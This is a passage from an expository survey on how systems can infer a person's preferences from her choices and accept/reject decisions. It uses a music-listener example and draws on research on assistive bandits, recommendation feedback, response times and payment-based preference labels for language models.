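Suppose the listener has heard three jazz pieces and three folk pieces, and now picks jazz 80% of the time. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.8) = 0.84$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.2) = -0.84$, the gap is $0.5 \times 0.84 + 0.5 \times 0.84 = 0.84$. This gap is measured in units of the scatter of her rewards, which is 2 points, so she currently thinks jazz is about $0.84 \times 2 \approx 1.7$ points better than folk.

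The next table shows how much the answer changes if the observer overestimates the share of jazz by half a percentage point.

| True share of jazz | Gap in her estimates | Gap the observer calculates | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.70 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 2.58 | 0.25 |

Once she picks jazz almost every time, very different gaps in utility lead to almost the same behaviour. Petriconi and colleagues therefore work backward to utilities only from rounds in which she picks something other than her usual favourite and both options had at least a set minimum probability of being picked.

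### How the observer learns the probabilities

A single choice doesn't show how likely it was. The observer needs 6,400 choices to measure a share of 80% with a standard error of half a percentage point. But the listener in the example has heard six pieces of music, and each new piece changes her estimates and therefore the share.

Petriconi and colleagues avoid this by studying learners who update only between batches, as some automated systems do. The probabilities stay fixed within a batch, so with 500 choices, an estimated share of 80% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. An error of that size changes the gap in the example by about 0.06. Their guarantee is looser because it covers every option and every batch at once. With four options and 20,000 rounds, there is a 95% probability that all the estimated shares are within 9.4 percentage points of the truth for batches of 500,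 and within 4.3 for batches of 2,000. Longer batches improve the observer's estimates but slow the learner down.

The error in the gap in any one round is at most

$$(\sigma_1 + \sigma_2) \times c \times \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the largest error in the shares and $c$ is the steepest slope of $\Phi^{-1}$ over the range of shares in use. Petriconi and colleagues add these errors up and divide by the total number of rounds. For a no-regret learner, this average goes to zero, but that is less reassuring than it sounds. Rounds that the observer doesn't invert count as zero error, and as the learner settles down, there are more and more of them. Petriconi and colleagues warn against reading the low averages in their tests with eight options as a sign of better inversion.

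They also extend the guarantee to learners whose rule only approximately matches the assumed one. The bound then grows with the mismatch in the choice probabilities and in the estimates. The effect can be large even between closely related rules. In the example with two options, a share of 80% implies a gap of 0.84 with the link $\Phi$, 0.60 under exact Thompson sampling, and 1.03 with the other link that Petriconi and colleagues use.

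The simulations used up to eight options, including a main test with four options whose true utilities ranged from 0 to 1. When the observer knew the learner's rule and the exact probabilities, the inversion was perfect apart from rounding. When the observer estimated the probabilities from batches, longer batches generally reduced the error. The simulations also tested the inversion on three learners whose rules differed from the one assumed, again with exact probabilities. With two or four options, the error was smallest for Thompson sampling and largest for a rule called Maillard sampling. When the observer was wrong about the learner's initial uncertainty, the error was largest early on and then faded.

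Those three-rule tests covered only rounds in which the learner's choice and her favourite each had a probability of at least 40%. With two equally familiar options and the link $\Phi$, that means a gap of at most about half of $\sigma$. The tests therefore show that the method works when the learner is nearly indifferent, but not how well it works for larger gaps under the wrong rule. For learners who update after every choice, Petriconi and colleagues also tried estimating the probabilities from the last 20, 50 or 100 choices. The estimates generally improved as the learner settled, but this method has no guarantee.

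### When the listener can only accept or reject

In all of these studies, the learner picks from the full set of options. If a listener instead accepts or rejects one offer at a time and changes her mind about folk music, her decisions may not show it until the service next offers her some.

A service can still estimate a gap from a rejection by the user in Yao and colleagues' model, though they use her rejections only to eliminate options. She rejects folk when its interval lies entirely below another option's, so at that moment the difference between her averages is about the sum of the two half-widths. Suppose α and ρ are both 1 and she first rejects folk after 190 pieces each of jazz and folk. The half-widths add up to 0.5, or 1 point on her scale. If the service had played her another 150 pieces of jazz before offering folk again, it could conclude only that the gap was between about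 0.9 and 1 point.

Early rejections can mislead a service about which option is better. The same listener rejected jazz after hearing one dull piece of jazz and one good piece of folk. The sum of the half-widths was then 2.35, so a service would conclude that folk was at least 4.7 points better. That is correct about her estimates, which differ by 5 points, but jazz is actually 1 point better. Guo and colleagues' listener doesn't make this mistake because her intervals are wide from the start. Their width depends on the 5,000 pieces she plans to hear rather than the number she has heard so far, so after one piece of each genre, her estimates would have to differ by 16.5 points for her to reject either.

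Choice probabilities are also harder to estimate from single offers, though repeating an offer can help a little. The listener learns nothing from an offer she rejects, so if she decides at random in the way Petriconi and colleagues assume, the service can repeat the offer under the same conditions until she accepts. Her estimate then changes, and the service has to start counting her responses again.

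If the alternative is always the radio, worth 5, the timing shows only how much worse than the radio the bad options are. A listener who drops a genre once its interval lies below 5 gives up techno after about 17 pieces and opera after 4 or 5, which shows that opera is about twice as far below the radio. She never stops accepting blues, jazz or folk, so the timing doesn't show how much she likes them.

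## What goes wrong when a system assumes that the person already knows what they want?

Unlike the observers in the last section, who only watched, a system that acts on what it infers affects what the person experiences, and so what she learns. If it assumes she already knows her tastes when she is still learning them, it can keep her from finding out that she is wrong about them.

Chan and colleagues study this problem in the *assistive multi-armed bandit*, in which a person and a robot share a bandit problem. Each round has three steps:

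1. The person suggests an option, based on the rewards she has had so far.
2. The robot decides which option to try. It knows all her suggestions and its own past choices, but none of the rewards.
3. The person experiences the reward.

In the music example, the listener asks for a kind of music and the service decides what to play. She can't skip what it plays, so this service, unlike those in earlier sections, can make her listen to jazz.

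### Helping someone who knows her own tastes

Chan and colleagues start with an informed person who sometimes asks for the wrong thing. She suggests each option $i$ with a fixed probability $f_i$, independently each time, and suggests the best option, $j^*$, most often. The robot plays whatever she has suggested most often so far. Its expected regret, however long this goes on, is at most

$$\sum_{i \ne j^*} \frac{\mu_{j^*} - \mu_i}{\left(\sqrt{f_{j^*}} - \sqrt{f_i}\right)^2}.$$

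Suppose the listener asks for jazz (worth 7) 60% of the time and for folk (worth 6) the other 40%. The formula gives a total loss of about 50 points, even over a million rounds, because folk becomes exponentially less likely to lead the count as requests accumulate. A service that played each request would lose 0.4 points a round and pass 50 points after 125 rounds.

In an ordinary bandit problem, regret must grow at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. Helping a learner can't be easier, because a single player who saw the rewards could work out what the listener would ask for and what the service would then play, and so do exactly as well as the two of them together.

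### How a greedy listener gets stuck

Playing the most requested option works well for the informed listener, but it can fail permanently with a *greedy* learner, who always asks for the option with the best average so far.

Say the listener knows folk well and correctly values it at 6. Jazz is worth 7 to her, but she has never heard any and guesses 6.5. After her first jazz piece, she estimates jazz's value as the average of the pieces she has heard. If folk and jazz are tied in the count, the service plays the one she requested most recently.

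| Round | Her estimate of jazz | She asks for | Requests so far (jazz–folk) | Service plays | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | jazz | 1–0 | jazz | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | jazz | 2–0 | jazz | 3 |
| 3 | 5.5 | folk | 2–1 | jazz | 6 |
| 4 | 5.7 | folk | 2–2 | folk | 7 |
| 5 | 5.7 | folk | 2–3 | folk | 5 |

In round 3 the service overrules her and plays jazz, because jazz still leads the count. A piece worth more than 7 would have brought her average for jazz back above 6, but this one is worth 6. In round 4 she asks for folk and hears folk. She learns nothing new about jazz, so she asks for folk again, and folk's lead in the count grows. Neither she nor the service will ever pick jazz again, and she loses an average of 1 point in every later round.

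Chan and colleagues' proof has the same two steps. Once the person and the robot both pick the familiar option in the same round, they pick it in every later round, and this happens with positive probability even when the other option is better. In the example, if jazz rewards scatter by 2 points, there is a 31% chance that her first jazz piece is worth less than 6, in which case both pick the familiar option from round 2 onward.

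The service also assigns very high probability to its wrong conclusion. If it assumes that she knows her favourite and asks for it 90% of the time, her first ten requests (two for jazz, eight for folk) favour folk by $9^6$, or more than 500,000 to 1. But the eight requests for folk aren't independent evidence, since they all reflect the same few pieces of jazz.

Even without the service, a greedy listener would have given up jazz after round 2, although the listener in Yao and colleagues' model would eventually have retried it. A better rule for the service would have helped her. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can bring the average regret per round down to zero if the person asks most often for whatever has the best average so far. The robot plays her most frequent request, except in certain rounds reserved for trying each option regardless of what she requests. These rounds keep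 getting rarer but never stop.

For example, the service might play jazz in rounds 10, 20, 40, 80 and so on. If the pieces in rounds 10 and 20 are worth 6 and 8, her average rises to 6.2 and she starts asking for jazz in round 21. By then folk leads the count by 18 to 2, so the service doesn't follow her requests until round 36. Over 5,000 rounds, this schedule forces jazz on her only nine times.

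In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) find the same conflict in expert advice, where the person is learning facts rather than tastes. In their example, an algorithm decides which of three medical tests a doctor will use to predict a patient's risk. The correct weights for the tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor uses 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Because she overweights the first test so much, her squared error is 0.2525 if she uses all three tests and 0.0925 if the algorithm withholds the first.

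Suppose the doctor learns a test's correct weight by using it once. With all three tests, her error is zero from the second patient on. Without the first test, it stays at 0.09. By the third patient, using all three tests gives a lower total error. Even with exact information about her mistake, the algorithm would prevent her from correcting it if it treated her current beliefs as fixed.

### The easiest learner to help

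A *win-stay, lose-shift* listener follows a much cruder strategy than the greedy listener. After a good piece she asks for the same kind of music again, and after a bad one she picks another kind at random. She never settles on one kind. If jazz is good 70% of the time and folk 50%, and these are the only choices, she spends 37.5% of her time on folk in the long run.

Yet Chan and colleagues prove that a robot and the person it helps can together achieve regret as low as the best possible in an ordinary bandit problem with visible rewards. Her next request reveals the last reward. After the service plays jazz, she asks for jazz if the piece was good and for something else if it was bad. The service therefore learns each reward one round late and can feed it to the best available bandit algorithm. It treats her requests as reports on the previous piece and doesn't have to grant them.

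Requests are less revealing when they come from a greedy listener, who always asks for the genre she has enjoyed most on average. If she has heard twenty jazz pieces and their average is high, she asks for jazz again whether or not she liked the last one.

Chan and colleagues make this precise with *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If any of $N$ options could equally well be the best, naming the best one takes $\log_2 N$ bits. Let $h_1, \dots, h_t$ be the person's suggestions, and suppose the robot's chance of playing the wrong option in round $t$ is at most $f(t)$. Then

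$$I(j^*; h_1, \dots, h_t) \ \ge\ (1 - f(t))\log_2 N - 1.$$

The robot can usually identify the best option only if her suggestions contain most of the information needed to name it. With 1,024 options and a 10% chance of error, they must contain at least 8 bits. An accept or reject decision carries at most one bit, so a service that sees only those decisions would need at least eight of them, however it chose its offers.

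The bound is weak for short lists. With two options it is never above zero. With four options and a 10% chance of error it requires 0.8 bits, although Fano's inequality, from which it is derived, requires 1.37. Meeting the bound is also necessary but not sufficient, since a robot could misread suggestions that contain plenty of information.

A robot's information about what a person wants has to come from the rewards she has experienced. If the robot always picks its best guess, it may run short of information, because she stops learning about the other options.

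### What the wrong assumption costs

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated people with four options and 50 rounds. Each option paid 1 or 0, and its chance of paying 1 was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The robot was a neural network that they trained separately for each kind of person. They used five kinds of learner:

- An *ε-greedy* learner picks the option with the best average 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random.
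- The win-stay, lose-shift learner follows the rule above.
- A Thompson sampler follows the randomised rule from the last section.
- An *upper-credible-limit* learner favours options that might turn out to be very good, with some randomness. Other researchers developed this rule as a model of human behaviour.
- A *Gittins index* learner uses the optimal strategy for an endless bandit problem in which later rewards count for less.

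In one test, which involved only inference, an observer saw five choices and estimated each option's chance of paying out. Chan and colleagues scored the estimate by the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the true values, so an observer who had seen nothing would score 0. The table gives these scores and the change in total reward over 50 rounds when a robot assisted the learner. Each observer or robot assumed either that the person followed the learning rule they actually used, or that the person was already informed and made occasional random mistakes.

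| Learner | Score, correct rule | Score, informed person | Change in reward, correct rule | Change in reward, informed person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

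For three of the five learners, an observer that assumed the person already knew what they wanted made a worse estimate than it would have by ignoring the person's choices. A robot that made the same assumption left four of the five worse off than if it had not interfered.

With the correct rule, the robot helped every learner except the one using the Gittins index, who had little room to improve. She did slightly worse with the robot because its training was imperfect; it could have avoided any loss by copying her. Assistance cut the win-stay, lose-shift learner's regret by more than half, to 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted learner.

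Chan and colleagues then compared 12 strategies, most of them variants of ε-greedy and Thompson sampling. Learners whose first five choices contained more information about the best option had lower regret with assistance (correlation −0.82). Within each family, learners using less random variants were easier to help. Some inconsistency made the settled listener easier to learn from, but a learner's choices already vary with her rewards, and extra randomness makes that connection harder to detect.

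A robot that knows a person is learning can still leave her worse off if it is wrong about how she learns. Chan and colleagues also tested each robot with the learners it hadn't trained with. Of the 20 mismatched pairs, 16 did better than the same learner with a robot that assumed she was informed, but in 11 the learner did worse than she would have alone. The Thompson sampler lost 1.53 points with a robot that expected a Gittins index learner, compared with 0.19 with one that assumed she was informed. The robot that expected an ε-greedy learner was the safest choice because it helped all four learners who could benefit.

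People may also misjudge the rewards they do see. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulated a person who feels losses more strongly than gains and overweights small probabilities. The robot assisting this person knew the exact form of the bias and saw which kind of outcome followed each choice, but not its value. When the riskier option was better, assistance raised the average return from 82.0 to 84.1, though the difference was not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.058$). An unbiased learner earned 100.4. When the safer option was better, the bias was useful, and correcting it lowered the return from 161.4 to 159.2.

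In another version of the assistive bandit, the robot decides each round whether to pick an option itself or let the person pick. If she is still learning what she likes, the trained robot first tries all the options so that she can experience them, then watches what she picks, and finally sticks with what looks like her favourite. If it trained with an informed person, it skips the first stage. BAIR, the algorithm that waits for a user to gain experience before it trusts her rejections, has much the same structure, although Yao and colleagues designed it by hand.

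### When people follow without checking

A system that treats every accepted recommendation as agreement can also go wrong with people who know exactly what they want. *Deviation-Based Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2021) studies a recommender that has information its users lack, such as a navigation app with traffic data. Local drivers know the roads better than the app. The app never observes how a trip went, so it has to learn about the roads from whether drivers follow its advice.

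Suppose a back road is normally worth 2 minutes more to a local driver than the main road, given everything he knows about both. The app has narrowed this advantage only to between 1 and 5 minutes, so it uses the midpoint, 3. Traffic shifts the advantage by a random amount each day, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The app measures today's shift, adds it to its 3-minute estimate and recommends whichever road comes out ahead.

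If the app recommends the back road, the driver infers that traffic probably favours it, by 6.2 minutes on average. He would ignore that recommendation only if the back road were normally more than 6.2 minutes worse. If the app recommends the main road, he would ignore the advice only if the back road were normally about 10 minutes better. The app has already ruled out both possibilities, so the driver follows every recommendation. The app learns nothing from his choices, although its estimate is still wrong.

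Komiyama and Noda prove that, in general, learning practically stops if the app always recommends one of two options. As the app's range of uncertainty narrows to a width $w$, its chance of learning anything from the next user falls to at most $e^{-C/w}$ for some constant $C$. Total regret then grows almost in proportion to the number of users.

Their solution is to add a third message for close calls, telling users that the app is "on the fence". In the example, the app might send it when its estimates for the two roads are within a minute of each other. The driver can then work out that traffic is adding about 3 minutes to the back road today. Since the back road's normal advantage is only 2 minutes, he takes the main road. The app learns that the advantage is less than 3 minutes, which halves its range of possible values.

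The app would send this message on about one trip in 13 with the traffic in the example. Drivers lose very little, because the app withholds its advice only when the two roads look almost equally good. As the app's range narrows, it sends the message less often. Komiyama and Noda prove that total regret then stays below a fixed limit, however many users there are.

In simulations with 10,000 users, average total regret was 11.82 when the recommender always picked an option and 0.127 when it could say it was undecided. The improvement is almost a hundredfold, but on the scale of the example, even 11.82 comes to less than a second per trip. A warning that Komiyama and Noda draw from their theory may matter more in practice. They say companies shouldn't use the share of recommendations that people follow to measure performance, because a high share may mean that the recommendations are good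 or that people have stopped relying on their own judgement.

The method depends on users who know their own values, and Komiyama and Noda assume that the recommender can identify these users. Suppose a newcomer wrongly believes that the back road is normally 4 minutes better. When the app is unsure which road is better and gives no advice, he takes the back road. The app then infers that the road's advantage is more than 3 minutes and permanently rules out the true value of 2. Withholding advice makes people's choices reflect their beliefs, even when those beliefs are wrong.

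### Refusing what is hard to judge

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, consider a different reason why a rejection may not reflect a person's values. An assistant proposes changes to something the user is working on, such as a piece of code, and she accepts or rejects each one. She knows what she wants, but a large change is hard to check, so she may reject it even if it is an improvement. The chance that she accepts is

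$$\sigma\big(\kappa\,[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)]\big),$$

where $\Delta V$ is how much better the proposal is for her than what she has now, $d$ is the size of the change and $g(d)$ is the effort of checking it. The number $\rho$ measures how much that effort puts her off, $\kappa$ measures how decisive she is, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

An assistant that assumes she can judge everything would conclude that she dislikes large changes. To avoid this mistake, it needs to learn $\rho$, but the proposals that reveal the most about $\rho$ are ones she will probably reject. In the paper's illustration, a change of size $d$ improves her work by $d$ and takes $d^2$ of effort to check, with $\rho = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 1$. She accepts a change of size 2 half the time. A change of size 3 gives about three times as much information about $\rho$, but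 she accepts it only 18% of the time.

An assistant that tries only to get its proposals accepted therefore learns slowly how much she can handle. In simulations, an assistant that looked two proposals ahead did better than these short-sighted ones when the main obstacle was the effort of checking. Zhu, Katt and Kaski did not test it with real users.

### Do real people respond like the simulated ones?

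Chan and colleagues' learners were all simulated too. The closest test with people is *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018), from the same research group. In it, 52 people played bandit games with six slot machines and 30 plays per game. In most games, people named a machine, saw which one an algorithm suggested and then made their final choice. The experiment shows how people who are still learning respond to advice, but it doesn't test whether a system can infer rewards from choices, because the algorithm saw the rewards.

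People switched to the algorithm's suggestion straight away only about 4% of the time, or roughly once per game, but the suggestions influenced their later choices. The most helpful algorithm explored less and less as the game went on. Without advice, people took an average of 5.4 plays to choose a machine that it would have suggested, compared with fewer than 2 when they could see its suggestions. A system that recorded only whether people accepted each suggestion immediately would have missed most of its influence.

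How well an algorithm performed alone was a poor predictor of how much it helped people. Two of the algorithms had almost the same regret alone, 22 and 23 points, but people advised by the first had about 6 points less regret than people advised by the second. A third algorithm, which explored very little, had a regret of 36 points alone, yet people did about as well with it as with the second.

The best adviser also seemed to depend on how a person explored. Of the 21 people who tried everything and then settled down, 57% got their best score with the algorithm that explored less over time. Of the 31 who kept exploring at the same rate, 16% got their best score with that algorithm and 39% with the one that explored very little. Pandya and colleagues sorted people into these groups by eye, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it fits the simulations in which help designed for one kind of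 learner harmed another.

Most recent theory about AI assistants still leaves out this kind of learning. Much of it uses *assistance games*, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends these games to about $10^{400}$ possible goals, but the person's behaviour in its model depends directly on the true goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with proven guarantees for repeated assistance games. In its model, the person's preferences can change from round to round, but she always knows her current ones. The assistant also sees the reward after each round, whereas a service that has only accept and reject decisions does not.

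Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not assume that the person already knows what they want. Their observer watches a learner without interfering, and they list as an open question how much more it could learn by acting through the person, as Chan and colleagues' robot does.

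## Which further observations recover what accept and reject decisions leave out?

A log of accepted and rejected offers doesn't show how strongly the person feels, whether her estimates are right, or what she would have thought of the things she turned down. Researchers have proposed several easy-to-collect additions to the log, but most measure only how strongly she feels, even when her feelings rest on a mistake.

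### How long she takes to decide

People tend to decide quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when the options are close. If the listener skips opera at once but hesitates before she skips techno, she probably dislikes opera more, even though the log records the two skips identically. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly everything. The skips alone can't distinguish mild from strong dislike, but the time each one takes might.

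Psychologists often describe such decisions with the *drift-diffusion model*. When an offer appears, the listener starts gathering impressions for and against it. Her running total begins at zero and moves by $r$ per unit of time on average, where $r$ is how much better the offer seems to her than the alternative. Random noise also pushes the total up and down. She accepts if it reaches an upper barrier at $a$ and rejects if it reaches a lower one at $-a$. A cautious person has barriers further from zero, so she takes longer and is more consistent.

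Write $Y = 1$ for a yes, $Y = -1$ for a no and $T$ for the time the decision takes. With the barrier at 1, the model gives

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2r}}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{\tanh r}{r}, \qquad r = \frac{E[Y]}{E[T]}.$$

The last formula holds because the total moves by $r$ per unit of time on average, so its average at the moment of decision is $r$ times the average decision time. At that moment the total equals $Y$, which is either 1 or −1, so its average is also $E[Y]$.

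The table applies this to the listener, with the radio as the alternative and one point of utility equal to one unit of $r$. I calculated the last column from the model, using the Fisher information from the earlier section on noisy choices.

| Gap $r$ | Chance of a yes | Average time | Untimed decisions that match 100 timed ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 100 |
| 1 (folk) | 88% | 0.76 | 181 |
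| 2 (jazz) | 98.2% | 0.48 | 682 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.33 | about 3,400 |
| 4 (blues) | 99.97% | 0.25 | about 19,000 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 | about 110,000 |

As $r$ increases from 3 to 5, the chance of a yes rises only from 0.9975 to 0.99995, while the average decision time falls from 0.33 to 0.20. Suppose she accepts all 100 offers. Without the decision times, the service can conclude only that she likes the music much better than the radio. If the 100 decisions took 20 units of time in total, the estimate of $r$ is 100/20 = 5, with a standard error of about 0.2. If they took 33 units, the estimate is about 3.

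A listener's response times add nothing when the two options are equally good, because her inconsistent answers already show how close the options are. Response times help most with music she loves or hates, where accept and reject decisions alone are least informative.

If her barrier is unknown, the ratio gives $r/a$ instead of $r$. The service can still infer that blues beats the radio by twice as much as jazz does, as long as she is equally cautious about both. But it can't distinguish a cautious listener with strong tastes from a less cautious one with mild tastes.

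### Do response times work in practice?

Li, Zhang and colleagues combined this formula with a bandit algorithm that searches for a person's best option within a fixed number of seconds. For each question, the algorithm divides the average answer by the average response time. It then fits an ordinary linear regression to these ratios to estimate how much weight the person gives each feature of the options.

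Li, Zhang and colleagues based their tests on three sets of recorded human decisions. In one, 42 people chose between gambles over food. In another, 39 people chose between two snacks. The third is close to the problem here, since 31 people gave yes-or-no answers to 17 snacks, each offered ten times against the same reference snack. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person and used the fitted models to simulate new answers. In all three cases, their algorithm picked the wrong option less often with response times than without them.

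Response times include the time people spend taking in the question, and this time varied between people and averaged about 0.4 seconds in the yes-or-no snack task. Not subtracting it made little difference to the results. But the simulated people were never distracted, and Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that wandering attention could make response times unreliable in online studies.

In these simulations, a choice-only algorithm that concentrated on close comparisons, such as jazz against something about equally good, did worse than one that didn't. Earlier advice favored close comparisons because a service that sees only choices learns the most per answer from them. But they also take people longest to answer, and the algorithm has to guess which comparisons are close before it knows the person's tastes.

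Most data sets for training AI systems contain each comparison only once, so there is no average time to divide by. The obvious remedy is to predict the average time from the features of the options, but any error in the prediction then carries over to the estimated utility. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, correct for this with a rough first estimate of the gap, $\tilde r$, which can come from the choices alone. If $t$ is the predicted time, they fit $r$ by minimising the average of

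$$\big(Y - (T - t)\,\tilde r - r\,t\big)^2.$$

Suppose the true gap is 2, so the average time is 0.48 and the average answer is 0.96. If the predicted time is 10% too high, simple division gives a gap of 1.82, which is 9% too low. With the same predicted time and a first estimate of 1.8, which is 10% too low, the corrected method gives 1.98. This is only about 1% too low because the corrected method's error depends on the product of the two errors.

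Sawarni and colleagues also prove that, if utility is a weighted sum of features, the error in estimates from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the true weights. When decision times are used as well, the variance grows linearly. The table shows the same pattern for a single comparison. A service needs about 54 times as many untimed decisions to keep the same precision when the gap goes from 3 to 5, but only about 1.7 times as many timed ones.

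Their method beat the one that uses only choices, both on artificial data and on about 500,000 generated images. However, they simulated every response time, including those for the images, with the same drift-diffusion model that the method assumes. The experiments therefore show that the statistical method works when response times follow that model, but they don't show that real people's response times contain the information it needs.

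*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes much less about response times and also tests its method on real ones. The method uses only the order of the times within a group of similar decisions, such as those of one person. If a person answered one comparison in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3, it trains the model to put a larger utility gap between the first pair of options. Grouping by person keeps a slow reader from being mistaken for someone with weak preferences.

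On artificial data with simulated times, the method matched the standard choice-only method with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. On real data from MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers compared AI answers, response times were not a useful signal. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this is because the workers also had to rate each answer in several categories and justify their choice, so the recorded time covered much more than the choice.

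Using agreement among the four workers who judged each pair raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of models that predict human judgements, by 3.0 percentage points. Using the workers' own statements about whether a preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. But agreement doesn't help a service learn one listener's tastes. If four people all prefer blues to folk, that shows the preference is common, but each of them might hold it only mildly.

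Response times are appealing mainly because they require no extra effort from the listener, but they are easy to misread. She may skip a song slowly because she was making tea, or quickly because she skips every song at that time of day. The service can also affect the times. If a song starts automatically unless she stops it, the log will contain many very quick acceptances.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

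A more direct approach is to ask her how much she cares. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm that learns only which of two responses is better can always choose the best of the available language models, so developers sometimes also need to know how much better it is.

Suppose two models differ on three prompts. On the first, model A avoids a dangerous medical error that model B makes. B has better spelling on the second and better style on the third. The table adds a second developer to this example from the paper, one who is building a writing tool and expects hardly any medical questions.

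| Prompt | Better model | Value of the difference to a general developer | Value to the writing-tool developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| medical advice | A | 100 | 0.3 |
| spelling | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| style | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The general developer should choose A, because 100 is more than 0.4, and the other developer should choose B, because 0.3 is less than 0.4. But they give the same answers to all three comparisons, so an algorithm that sees only those answers must choose the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them. The proof in the paper has the same structure and needs only two prompts. More comparisons of this kind don't help, since the two developers would agree on those as well.

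Developers usually get around this by inferring the strength of a preference from choice frequencies, much as the music service did with the moody listener. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone would choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice, and a correctly spelled answer over the same answer with an obvious mistake, so the frequencies are almost equal even though the medical choice matters more. Real data sets also rarely repeat a comparison often enough to estimate a frequency.

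The proposed alternative is to ask people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. The person names an amount directly, rather than answering a series of yes-or-no questions about prices or gambles, as in the earlier sections' methods for valuing a single item. If people report these amounts accurately and the data cover every prompt and response, training on the amounts leads to the best available model.

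Whitfill and Slocum collected payment judgements from five labellers on more than 25,000 pairs of responses. The labellers reported that naming an amount made each comparison take about 6% to 10% longer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with a squared error 56% lower than a model trained only on the choices. The lower error suggests the amounts aren't just noise, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because only the first model was trained to predict amounts.

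A better test asked labellers to choose between two whole models that differed on just three prompts. The payment-based method picked the model that the labeller preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, and the choice-only method did so in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. In those, the payment-based method was right 92% of the time and the other 33%. (These add up to more than 100% because either answer counted as right when the labeller had no preference.)

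The gains were smaller when they trained a full language model on the data.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

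The payment-trained model got about as many comparisons right, but more of the important ones. It did worse on style, as we would expect if people care less about style. On Arena-Hard it won 55% more often but still lost the great majority of its matches.

### Can we trust a stated payment?

Labellers in this study didn't pay the amounts they stated, so one who says that a better answer is worth 5 dollars would lose nothing by saying 50. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by that person's standard deviation, so exaggerating everything tenfold has no effect on the adjusted amounts. If a labeller exaggerates only about medical errors, because that seems responsible, the adjustment can't correct it. It also removes real differences between people, since a labeller who cares deeply about every answer ends up on the same scale as one who hardly cares.

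If labellers paid real money, exaggerating would cost them, but the amounts would depend on income, as with the concert ticket. Labellers could instead divide a fixed budget among improvements, an option Whitfill and Slocum leave to future work. Someone who puts 90% of the budget on the medical answer has little left for spelling, so labellers have to make trade-offs even if the money is imaginary.

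The listener would also have reasons to misstate how much she values jazz. She should name a low price if she thinks the service will charge her more once it knows she loves jazz, and a high price if she thinks it will play more of whatever she values highly.

### Seeing what she took instead

When the listener rejects jazz, the service often doesn't know what she chose instead. In *The Nah Bandit*, Zhou, Cho and Wu (2024) study cases where the recommender does see that choice. Their example is a shop assistant who recommends something, hears "nah", and then sees what the customer buys from the same shelf.

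Observing what a person chooses instead of a rejected recommendation can add a lot of ordinal information. Suppose a listener can choose from blues, jazz, folk, techno and opera, and the assistant recommends jazz. If she takes blues, she has ranked it above the other four genres.

However, the recommendation can change her choice. Suppose it makes an option seem 1.5 points better to her. If the assistant recommended folk (6), it would seem worth 7.5, and she would take it over jazz (7). An assistant that ignored this effect would conclude that she likes folk better. If she turns down the recommended folk and takes blues, the evidence is stronger, because blues must be more than 1.5 points better than folk.

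Zhou and colleagues handle this by treating "recommended" as one more feature of an option and estimating its weight along with the others'. To learn about a new user quickly, their algorithm also groups past users with similar weights and works out which group she resembles. After each choice she makes, it treats every group whose typical member would have chosen differently as a less likely match. This works whether or not she followed the recommendation.

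In simulations based on a survey of 43 people, drivers chose between a normal route and a slower one with lower emissions. The algorithm had the lowest regret whether recommendations had no pull on their choices, some pull or a very strong pull. XGBoost, a standard prediction method that ignores the pull, came second when there was none and got much worse as the pull increased. The algorithm also did best on data from a restaurant recommendation system in Chicago. Its weakness is that it never learns anyone's exact tastes, only those of the closest group, so its regret bound keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

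The theory's definition of regret counts a recommendation as a mistake whenever the person takes something else. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues show that the bound on regret gets lower as people follow recommendations more. An assistant that everyone obeys makes no mistakes by this measure, but it may have stopped learning, like the navigation app in Komiyama and Noda's model.

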